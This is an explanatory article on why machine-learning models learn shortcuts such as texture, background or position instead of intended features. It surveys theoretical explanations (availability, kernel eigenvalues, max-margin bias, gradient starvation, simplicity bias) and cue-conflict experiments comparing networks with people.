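# Surface Similarity and Conceptual Fit in AI Generalization

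## What surface similarity and conceptual fit mean

Surface similarity is likeness in features that are easy to detect, such as texture, wording or topic, whether or not they matter to the task. Conceptual fit is the relation that people judge relevant to the task's purpose. AI systems that learn from examples sometimes learn surface similarity when their developers wanted conceptual fit, and some of the results look absurd.

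A rolled-up umbrella looks like a walking stick, is the same kind of thing as a parasol, and goes with a raincoat. Which of these is the right match depends on the purpose. A person trying to hook a hat down from a high shelf can use the walking stick, a person who wants shade needs the parasol, and a person packing for a wet week should add the raincoat. Shape is what matters for reaching the hat, so matching things by their looks is a mistake only when the purpose calls for something else.

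Psychologists call the link between umbrella and parasol taxonomic (same kind) and the link between umbrella and raincoat thematic (same situation). Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, a review of eye-tracking research, give the examples dog–cat and dog–leash. They add a third relation, how well a word or object suits its particular setting, and warn that all three are distinct but tend to occur together in everyday data.

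Adults switch between such links with little trouble. In *Anterior Temporal Lobe Morphometry Predicts Categorization Ability*, Garcin, Urbanski and colleagues (2018) showed 50 healthy adults sets of three black-and-white drawings, one at the top of the screen and two below. Participants matched or contrasted the drawings by shape in some blocks and by category in others, where category could mean the same kind of thing (fruits) or the same situation (rugby). In half of the sets, the shape match and the category match were different drawings. Participants got 3.2% of the answers wrong overall and were about equally accurate under both instructions, but they were faster for shape (1.90 seconds on average) than for category (2.14 seconds). The task was easy, so the low error rate may not carry over to harder material, but the right answer for the same sort of drawing depended on the instruction.

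*Co-activation of Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Spoken Word Comprehension* summarises research in which people were asked which of two options was most related to a target, without being told what kind of relation to look for. They tended to choose by kind for animals and by shared use for tools.

### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow". Nobody can write down a complete rule for recognising cows, so the developer collects correctly labelled photographs and uses a procedure to find a rule. The model has many adjustable values, called parameters, which usually start out random. The model labels an example, a formula called the loss function measures how wrong the label is, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next answer. After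 many repetitions, the model gets most of the labels right.

A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, from the brightness of one pixel to the colour of a bird's wing. Training favours any rule that lowers the error, whichever features it uses, and many different rules may lower it equally well. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. They give the example of a model that classifies photos of cows and camels. The cows are mostly in pastures and the camels in deserts, so the model can do well by relying on the ground, but it then tends to label a cow on sand as a camel.

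### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Many systems compare items rather than label them, for instance to find the document closest to a search query. They represent each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare embeddings by distance or angle.

Suppose that each list has just two numbers, the first for how long and thin the object is and the second for how much it has to do with rain. The umbrella might be (3, 4), the walking stick (5, 0) and the raincoat (0, 5). Each list is also an arrow on a sheet of graph paper, drawn from the origin to that point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

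cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

For the umbrella and the walking stick, the top of the fraction is 3×5 + 4×0 = 15 and the bottom is 5×5 = 25, which gives 0.6. For the umbrella and the raincoat, the fraction is 20/25, or 0.8, so the raincoat is the better match by this measure. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles, such as those of the stick and the raincoat, score 0.

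Suppose a different training method had put the umbrella at (4, 3), giving shape a little more weight. The scores would swap, to 0.8 for the walking stick and 0.6 for the raincoat. The umbrella and the formula are the same, but the answer changes because training gave the umbrella different numbers.

Cosine ignores the length of the arrows, so an umbrella at (6, 8) would get the same scores as one at (3, 4). Google's teaching material on machine learning lists two alternatives. One is the straight-line distance between the ends of the arrows. The other is the dot product, which is just the top of the fraction and grows with the arrows' length. The choice of measure does not determine what the numbers stand for.

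Text embeddings typically contain a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, and a single number seldom has a meaning that people can interpret. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, explains that the kind of similarity an embedding captures depends entirely on what the model was trained to do. A model trained to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct answer, because the two use very different words. Velichkovsky's group cautions against equating cosine similarity with similarity as people judge it, since closeness can come from being the same kind of thing, from occurring in the same situations, from words that often appear together, or from a mixture of these. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, object to the standard measures for images because they return one score whether the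 user cares about colour, pose or background.

### Shortcuts, core features and spurious correlations

Researchers usually test a model by splitting the available examples at random, training on one part and testing on the other. They call this an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. The test examples are new to the model but come from the same source as the training examples, so if the cows in the training images stand on grass, the cows in the test images do too. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as images of cows on a beach.

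The current vocabulary for what goes wrong between the two tests comes largely from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Researchers already knew many of the failures under separate names, such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. The paper argues that these were symptoms of one problem and uses a toy example to show it.

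Researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and label, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position. It could also have classified the training pictures by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

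From this they drew up a scheme that sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Applied to the stars and moons, it looks like this:

| Type of rule | Example | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | New pictures, positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Memorise each training picture | Passes | Fails | Fails |
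| Shortcut | Go by position | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Intended | Go by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The standard test catches the first two types but cannot separate the last two, so high scores on it are weak evidence about which rule a model has learned. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version by three of the same researchers, points out that position and shape were equally valid solutions under the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. The learner's design also matters, since a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have used this shortcut.

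A core feature is one that the task's designers intend a model to use, which is shape in the example. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general, here the link between position and label. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

Shortcuts also occur in higher-stakes tasks. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that staff place at the edge of the picture. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, so the classifier could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital while learning little about lungs.

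*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, describes two sources of spurious correlations in data. Some correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water than landbirds, so a model that sorts birds by background is using a true fact. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The survey adds that if the task is to sort birds by habitat, the background becomes the core feature and the bird's appearance becomes the distraction. As in the umbrella example, which link is right depends on the purpose.

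Authors still define these terms in different ways. *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting such correlations, requires a core feature to cause the correct label. In its example, models sort celebrity photographs into blond and not blond, where hair colour is the core feature and gender is only correlated with it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead uses a statistical test, under which a feature is spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not in later use. Taken literally, that test would not classify position as spurious in the stars and moons example, even though the network relied on it, because shape alone already determines the label of every training picture and position adds nothing. Defining the core feature by the designers' intention avoids this problem. It also covers comparisons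 like the umbrella's, where no cause makes the parasol or the raincoat correct.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, but Bell and Wang found that only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed used a causal definition. Other objections to a correlation were far more common: that it would not carry over to new data (44% of papers), that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%), or that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could give more than one reason.

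### What counts as absurd

That last and least common objection comes closest to what "absurd" means here. An absurd error is one that a person would not make because the feature linking the two things is plainly irrelevant to them. Mistaking a mule for a horse is an ordinary error. Geirhos and colleagues cite errors that are absurd in this sense, including those of a network that described a green hillside with no animals on it as "a herd of grazing sheep" and others that were highly certain an abstract pattern was a guitar.

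A shortcut can look absurd and still work. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. A model that predicted the tide from the brightness of the night would look foolish, because moonlight does not move the sea. But tides and moonlight both follow the phases of the moon, so the predictions might be fairly good. A shortcut can also do damage without looking odd to anyone, particularly when it repeats a prejudice that people share.

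The definition relies on human judgment, which has weaknesses as a standard. Bell and Wang note that most psychological research draws its participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. In medicine, the aim may be to do better than people rather than to copy them. People also disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues asked raters which of three images was the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting or pose. Two randomly chosen raters gave the same answer 67.5% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers deliberately made these images hard to judge, so agreement on everyday cases is probably higher. Still, it seems safest to reserve "absurd" for cases where almost everyone would reject the link.

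People make surface errors too. They recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, students pass multiple-choice exams by rote, and people looking for a useful analogy often recall a story with the same topic instead of one with the same structure. However, missing context affects human recognition much less than recognition by the networks Geirhos and his co-authors discuss. A fair comparison therefore has to give people and models the same task, without assuming that people would get everything right.

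Several kinds of evidence bear on why models make such errors and how often. Mathematical arguments can show which features a learner will favour under stated assumptions, though real data may not meet those assumptions. Experiments that set two cues against each other, such as shape and texture, show which one a model relies on, but the materials are artificial and give no error rate for ordinary use. Tests of analogy and word grouping check whether a model can find a shared structure when a shared topic is easier to choose. Tests using document search and practical advice are closer to daily life, and researchers can check whether a single fact changes the answer by using two questions that differ only in that fact. Records from recommendation systems come from real customers, but they rarely show why a bad suggestion appeared. Studies of human judgment provide the standard for all of these,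 and researchers have also used such judgments to train models.

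## Formal arguments about which features a learner relies on

### Why similarity needs weights

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if similarity is measured by counting shared properties, and every possible grouping of things counts as a property, then any two different things are as similar as any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because a duckling and a swan come out as similar as two swans.

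Four objects are enough to show how the argument works: an umbrella, a walking stick, a parasol and a raincoat. If a property is defined by which objects have it, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible properties, because each object can either have it or lack it. The umbrella and the parasol share a property when both have it. Each of the other two objects can still have it or lack it, so the pair shares 2 × 2 = 4 properties: one that only these two have, one that they share with just the walking stick, one that they share with just the raincoat, and one that all four have. Every other pair, including the umbrella and the walking stick, also shares 4. With n objects there are 2ⁿ possible properties, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

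Every pair also differs on the same number of properties. The umbrella and the parasol each have four properties that the other lacks, so they share 4 of the 12 properties that at least one of them has. This proportion is one third for every pair.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson argues that it is hard to avoid this result by denying that arbitrary groupings, such as "is a parasol or a raincoat", are real properties. Excluding the properties that nothing has does not help, because no two objects share them anyway. Keeping only the most specific properties, each of which describes an object completely, gives every pair of different objects a score of zero, because no two share any. Blumson argues that an influential theory by the philosopher David Armstrong, which admits "red and square" but not "red or square" or "not red", also gives every pair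 a score of zero. Blumson's own solution is to weight properties by their importance.

Giving the properties different weights breaks the tie. Suppose that a folding canopy, the property that only the umbrella and the parasol have, counts ten times and every other property counts once. The umbrella and the parasol then share 13 points out of 21, while the umbrella and the walking stick share 4.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that the importance of shared features could provide a fixed standard of similarity. In his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", he gives the example of luggage at an airport check-in desk. A bystander may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Saying how the bags are similar removes the ambiguity but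 makes the word "similar" redundant, since calling two bags similar in being heavy just means that both are heavy.

Goodman applies the same argument to prediction. Any new point on a graph lies on some curve that also passes through all the earlier points. The future will therefore resemble the past in some way whatever happens, so assuming that it will doesn't help anyone make a prediction until they choose a curve. Developers face this problem when infinitely many functions fit their training examples.

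*Similarity After Goodman* (2011) accepts that the critique has valuable insights but argues, using psychological models such as Amos Tversky's, that it does not justify giving up on similarity. A more direct reply for machine learning is that no real learner treats all groupings equally, because its design, the scale of its inputs and its training procedure all make some groupings easier to learn than others. The ugly duckling theorem therefore does not show that learning is impossible or that surface matches are inevitable, but it does show that how a learner judges similarity has to depend on some set of weights, which may not be the weights people would choose.

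### Predictivity and availability

Developers usually hope that a model will give the most weight to the features that best predict the right answer. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this quality predictivity: how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. They distinguish it from availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input. To study the two separately, they generated artificial data in three steps:

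1. Choose a label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often.
2. Draw a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c from bell curves centred on y × μ_s and y × μ_c. The larger μ is, the more often the feature has the same sign as the label. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%.
3. Multiply each feature by a scale factor, spread it across the model's 100 input numbers in its own random direction, and add the two results together. A larger scale factor makes the feature more available.

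They also varied availability with a method they call nesting. It passes a feature through several layers of a random network before the model receives it, so the model has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

Relying partly on the shortcut feature is not necessarily a mistake, since it carries real information about the label. When the shortcut predicts 85% of labels and the core feature 90%, with the correlation between them that the researchers used, the best possible classifier still gives the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the core feature. The measure of bias has to allow for this:

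reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best classifier

Here n is the number of test points, which cover all combinations of the two features evenly, and ŷ is the model's answer, coded as 1 or 0. With four test points, one for each combination of signs, a model that uses only the shortcut answers 1 for the two points where z_s is positive. The first sum is 2, the second is 1 − 1 = 0, and reliance is (2/4) × 2 = 1. A model that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

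When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it even though it was the worse predictor, with a bias of 0.53 in one case. Making the network deeper increased the bias on the same data, and nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut had a similar effect.

Linear models, which only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, showed little bias. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one. (A common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.)

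Hermann and colleagues then turned the same data into pictures of a circle and a square, with each shape's colour representing the value of one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the colour of a circle four times the size of the square, even when the square's colour was the better predictor. Backgrounds may influence image classifiers so much partly because they fill much of a photograph.

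### The neural tangent kernel

One explanation for these findings uses the neural tangent kernel, a tool for predicting how a network's outputs change during training. When a training step adjusts the parameters to raise the output for one photograph, the outputs for other photographs also change. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a training step on input x changes the output for input x′. It is the dot product of two lists, one giving how much the output for x would change if each parameter changed slightly, and the other giving the same for x′. Two inputs with a high kernel value are similar for the purposes of training, even if people see them as different.

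For a linear model, the sensitivities are the input numbers, so the kernel is the dot product of the inputs. In the earlier example, the umbrella's dot product was 15 with the walking stick and 20 with the raincoat. Suppose somebody records the first number, for shape, in units a tenth of the size. The umbrella changes from (3, 4) to (30, 4) and the stick from (5, 0) to (50, 0), so their dot product rises to 1,500, while the umbrella's dot product with the raincoat stays at 20. A correction to the model's output for the umbrella would now affect its output for the stick much more than its output for the raincoat.

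The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a square table. Mathematicians can break this table down into independent patterns, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. One pattern might be "high for every photograph taken on water, low for every photograph taken on land". In an extremely wide network the kernel hardly changes during training. If the loss is the squared difference between output and label, the error along pattern i then shrinks according to a simple rule:

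remaining error = starting error × e^(−ηλᵢt)

where λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue, η is the size of the training steps and t is the training time. When ηt = 1, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 4 has about 2% of its error left, and a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 has 37%. A developer who stops training at that point has a model that has learned the strong pattern and much less of the weak one.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to compare two features, each with a scale a and a class mean μ. They proved that in a two-layer linear network, a larger scale gives a feature no advantage. In their approximation of a two-layer ReLU network, the model is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ. By this rule, the model is more sensitive to a feature that predicts 85% of labels than to one that predicts 90% if the first feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times the second's.

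The proof assumes that each class forms one tight cluster, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a simpler formula. It measures sensitivity by taking successive derivatives, and the first eight show no difference between the features. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias, but it is weak evidence that the bias is large; the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### Unequal groups in linear networks

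Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove that linear networks can learn shortcuts too if some groups of examples greatly outnumber others. They treat the training data as clusters. In a set of bird photographs, for example, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land might each make up 45% of the data, and waterbirds on land and landbirds on water 5% each.

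Each cluster has a share of the data, π, and a mean at a distance m from the origin. V is the average variance within the clusters, or how widely the examples scatter around their means. If the means lie at right angles to each other and the loss is squared error, the direction towards a cluster's mean has this eigenvalue and this weight after training:

λ = V + πm²

w = πm / (V + πm²)

The weight is positive or negative depending on the cluster's label. With m = 1 and V = 1, the results are as follows:

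| Cluster's share of the data | Eigenvalue | Final weight | Final weight if V = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.45/1.45 ≈ 0.31 | 0.45/0.451 ≈ 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05/1.05 ≈ 0.05 | 0.05/0.051 ≈ 0.98 |

The network learns the large cluster's direction faster than the small cluster's and ends up giving it more than six times as much weight. If the scatter is the same in every cluster and every direction, the network would correctly label about 76% of new photographs from a large cluster and about 54% of those from a small cluster, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

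Scatter causes the imbalance. The numerator of w measures how strongly a direction goes with the label across the whole dataset, and the denominator measures how much the data vary along that direction. A small cluster adds little to the numerator, while the scatter of all the other examples still adds to the denominator. Without scatter, the cluster's share cancels out and the weight is 1/m. Lim and colleagues found the same effect in a small ReLU network trained on four clusters, where the class boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the clusters were widely scattered.

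The researchers acknowledge that in the formulas, the eigenvalue keeps rising as m grows but the weight eventually falls. A direction that the network learns quickly therefore doesn't always have the most influence in the end.

Two differences help explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased. First, the theorem in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* assumes almost no scatter, and without scatter Lim's weights are nearly equal too. Second, in the paper's experiments, which did include scatter, "bias" meant relying on the shortcut more than the best classifier would. That classifier was linear, and a linear model trained for long enough with squared error learns nearly the same classifier, so its measured bias is close to zero.

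The weights in Lim's formula are likewise the best linear fit to the training data. They lead to more errors when the mix of groups changes, for instance when landbirds on water become common. A linear model can thus learn a shortcut even when it fits its training data as well as a linear model can. The nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut even more than the training data justified.

### The loss function and the margin

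The choice of loss function matters as well. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always matched the label. Another, on a scale ten times as large, matched it 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly. On test data in which the larger feature matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, while using only the feature that always matched would have given 100%.

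They trace this to the standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The margin is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the model is more confident in that right answer. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. When a linear model can separate the classes, training moves it towards the max-margin solution, which uses the smallest possible weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

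A preference for small weights favours the large shortcut feature, because it needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce a margin of 1, whereas the perfect feature needs a weight of 1. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 of the training examples, but the model can memorise those by using the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut's scale is large enough.

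Squared error would not have had this effect on their data. The perfect feature fits every label exactly, so the best fit gives it all the weight, and enlarging a competing feature does not change that solution. This helps explain why Hermann's linear models, which used squared error, showed so little bias even when the shortcut was much larger in scale.

As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that push all examples towards the same margin. They prove that only the perfect feature can achieve this in their linear set-up. These losses also reduced shortcut learning in several image and text tasks. Lim and colleagues reply that the max-margin bias cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. They show that a strong penalty on large outputs makes cross-entropy behave like squared error, which still gives large clusters too much influence.

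Both theorems can be true because they describe different data. Puli's data contain a perfect feature that a linear model can use directly, and Lim's overlapping clusters do not. Photographs of birds fall in between, because the bird's body determines the label but no weighted sum of pixels can identify the body.

### Starvation and simplicity

Cross-entropy can also cause one feature to slow the learning of another. The more confidently a model classifies an example correctly, the smaller the gradient from that example. The gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a quickly learned feature has raised the margin to 5, any slower feature in the same example gets little more than 1% of the gradient available at the start. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation,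 in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rare ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks when the two features have unequal strength and their learning is linked.

It also gives an example with two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary, but penalising large outputs did.

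Gradient starvation can protect a model from overfitting by making it ignore weaker features, provided the dominant feature remains reliable when the model is used. Hermann and colleagues object that the paper's notion of "strength" combines a feature's predictivity with its availability, so it cannot show which of the two gave the feature its initial advantage.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, suggest that the head start comes from simplicity. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. In their informal example of telling white swans from bears, one simple cut by colour gets only polar bears wrong. Shape could be right almost every time, but it needs a complicated boundary.

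Neural networks trained on artificial data where a simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label perfectly used only the simple one. Shuffling the simple feature's values among the examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex features made no difference. The networks still relied on the simple feature when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the complex features could have given 100%. Training several networks and combining their answers did not solve the problem.

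These demonstrations depend on data whose features were defined in advance. Each image in one dataset, for instance, joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out this limitation in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, and rigorously define and analyze simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

The simplicity results fit poorly with the max-margin explanation. In Shah's data, the boundary with the widest margin would have combined the simple and complex features, but the networks learned one that passed close to the data. Puli's team relied on a theorem about linear models, which does not cover these networks. Scale, simplicity and frequency may all make a feature available. If so, shortcuts need not all arise from the same mechanism.

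### Training as a game

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, use a stricter definition, in which a core feature is one that two inputs share exactly when they have the same label. Whether another feature is a shortcut depends on the model. The test uses pairs of inputs that share one of the two features but differ in the other. The candidate feature is a shortcut if differences in it lead the model to give different answers, wrongly, more than differences in the core feature do.

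A core feature can therefore never be a shortcut. However, the researchers prove that any model with less than perfect accuracy has some shortcut under this definition, so the definition is too broad to separate absurd errors from ordinary ones.

They then treat training as a game. Each training example is a player with two strategies, pushing the network towards the core feature or towards the shortcut. The payoff is the fall in that example's own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. The shortcut strategy wins in the long run when every training step uses all the examples, but the core strategy wins when each step uses a small random batch, because the randomness can move a population of players away from the shortcut after it has settled there.

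In an experiment with coloured digits, small-batch and full-batch training both fitted the training data perfectly. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 98.06% with small-batch training and 97.10% with full-batch training. The networks' internal responses grouped the images by digit after small-batch training and by colour after full-batch training.

The proof assumes that the network has already split into separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, and that each example contains only one of each. Hermann's networks still showed a strong shortcut bias when trained on batches of 64, which qualifies the proof's encouraging result for small batches. Li and colleagues themselves note that a network that learns much of the shortcut early may be unable to recover.

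### Large pretrained systems

The theorems apply to simplified settings in which a researcher has specified the features, usually two, and knows how well each predicts the label. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, and its training is not a single task with one core feature. None of these proofs covers the usual training sequence, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and is then trained further on people's preferences or on whether its answers are correct.

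The kernel results also assume that the kernel stays fixed, which is roughly true of extremely wide networks under particular conditions. Practical networks build new features as they train, so a feature that is hard to extract at first may become easy later. This matters more with pretraining, in which a model learns from a broad dataset before developers adapt it to a task, because the features available to the adapted model depend on what it learned before.

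Two small tests suggest that pretraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hermann and colleagues took an image network already trained to classify a large collection of photographs and retrained only its last layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Pretraining made the network better at using the bird to classify the image, but its accuracy still depended on the size of the bird and the clarity of the background.

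Lim and colleagues measured availability in a pretrained ResNet-18, using photographs of birds and of celebrities. The labels that the network relied on matched the kernel's strongest patterns better than the correct labels did. But the researchers had identified those labels from the network's predictions, so this was not an independent test of whether availability can predict a shortcut in advance.

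The theorems also do not predict how often a system in daily use will make such errors, which depends on how often people give it cases where the easy feature and the right one point to different answers.

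## Experiments that separate competing cues in image and text classifiers

A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct label does not reveal which of the two a network used. In a cue-conflict test, researchers build an input in which two cues point to different answers, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and record which answer the network gives. The test requires only the answers, so researchers can also give it to people.

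### Texture and shape

One early version, from 2018, used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. According to *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, the image network VGG-19 ranked the shape's label first for only 5 of them. On average, that label ranked 209th among the network's possible answers. Shape mattered more than texture for manufactured and rigid objects, and less for animals.

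Geirhos and others published the best-known version a year later in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). CNNs are convolutional networks, and ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers made 1,280 images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes and textures came from 16 everyday categories. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then picked a category. The networks had learned 1,000 narrower labels, which the researchers grouped into the same 16 categories.

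The score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who was not involved in the work, found the result less odd than it looks. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," he told Quanta Magazine for its article *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Texture is highly available to a network because far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and because the network's first steps detect small local features.

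On this measure, the gap has since narrowed a lot. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a very large network of a newer design, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other from its first layer.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in the journal *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline. No network fully matched the human pattern of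 results across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* describes a similar gap for broken outlines. Fifty people stayed highly accurate when they saw only scattered fragments of an object's edges, while most of the more than 1,000 models tested scored close to chance. Only models trained on billions of images came near human accuracy.

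These two studies remove texture, whereas the image of the cat with elephant skin has a misleading texture. A network that fails on silhouettes might still classify an ordinary photograph by shape, and it may fail partly because it was trained on so few silhouettes. The newer results therefore show that networks recognise whole shapes less well than people do, but they don't show that today's networks would classify the cat as an elephant.

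Researchers also disagree about whether the original experiment measured a preference for texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises the experiment for forcing a choice between two cues. It instead suppresses shape, texture or colour, one at a time, and measures how much accuracy falls. In these tests, convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, rather than on texture. Newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance, and models trained on images paired with text came closest to people. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite images relied more on texture.

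Kayyam (2026), by contrast, argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will stay biased towards texture however much data they are trained on, because the bias comes from their architecture. He attributes much of the apparent conflict in the literature to differences in method.

This dispute is partly about terminology. If texture is shape at a fine scale, then "local shape" and "texture" overlap, and both sides agree that these networks make too little use of the whole outline. A test of that narrower point should hold the local detail fixed. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) does this with pairs of pictures built from the same pieces in different arrangements, so that one shows, say, a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both. Scores varied widely across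 86 models, and the best came from transformers trained without labels or on images with captions. The researchers conclude that networks should combine texture and shape instead of relying on only one.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that most tests of shape have relied on the external contour, although inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, particularly from unusual angles. Its datasets include 120,000 images that show three-dimensional models from many viewpoints, with the models' textures replaced.

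### Equally useful cues

ImageNet photographs leave it unclear whether a network relies on texture because texture is easier to extract than shape or because it predicts ImageNet's labels better. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2022) removed the second possibility with a training set-up called WCST-ML. It is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test in which people have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number.

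An example with three labels shows the design. Every training picture labelled 1 contains a small red square, every picture labelled 2 a medium green ellipse, and every picture labelled 3 a large blue heart. Colour, size and shape each predict the label perfectly, so a network could use any of them. The test pictures mix these values, so a heart may be small and green. If the network labels that picture 2, it used colour. A label of 1 would mean it used size, and 3 would mean it used shape. The answers of a network that used only colour would match the colour's label in every test picture and the shape's label in about a third of them.

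With simple geometric pictures, the networks tended to rely on colour. With photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age could each predict the label, they tended to rely on ethnicity. The researchers found that far more settings of a network's parameters produce a rule based on these preferred cues than one based on the others, so training is more likely to arrive at such a rule. They attribute this to simplicity, meaning that a rule about colour takes less information to describe than a rule about shape.

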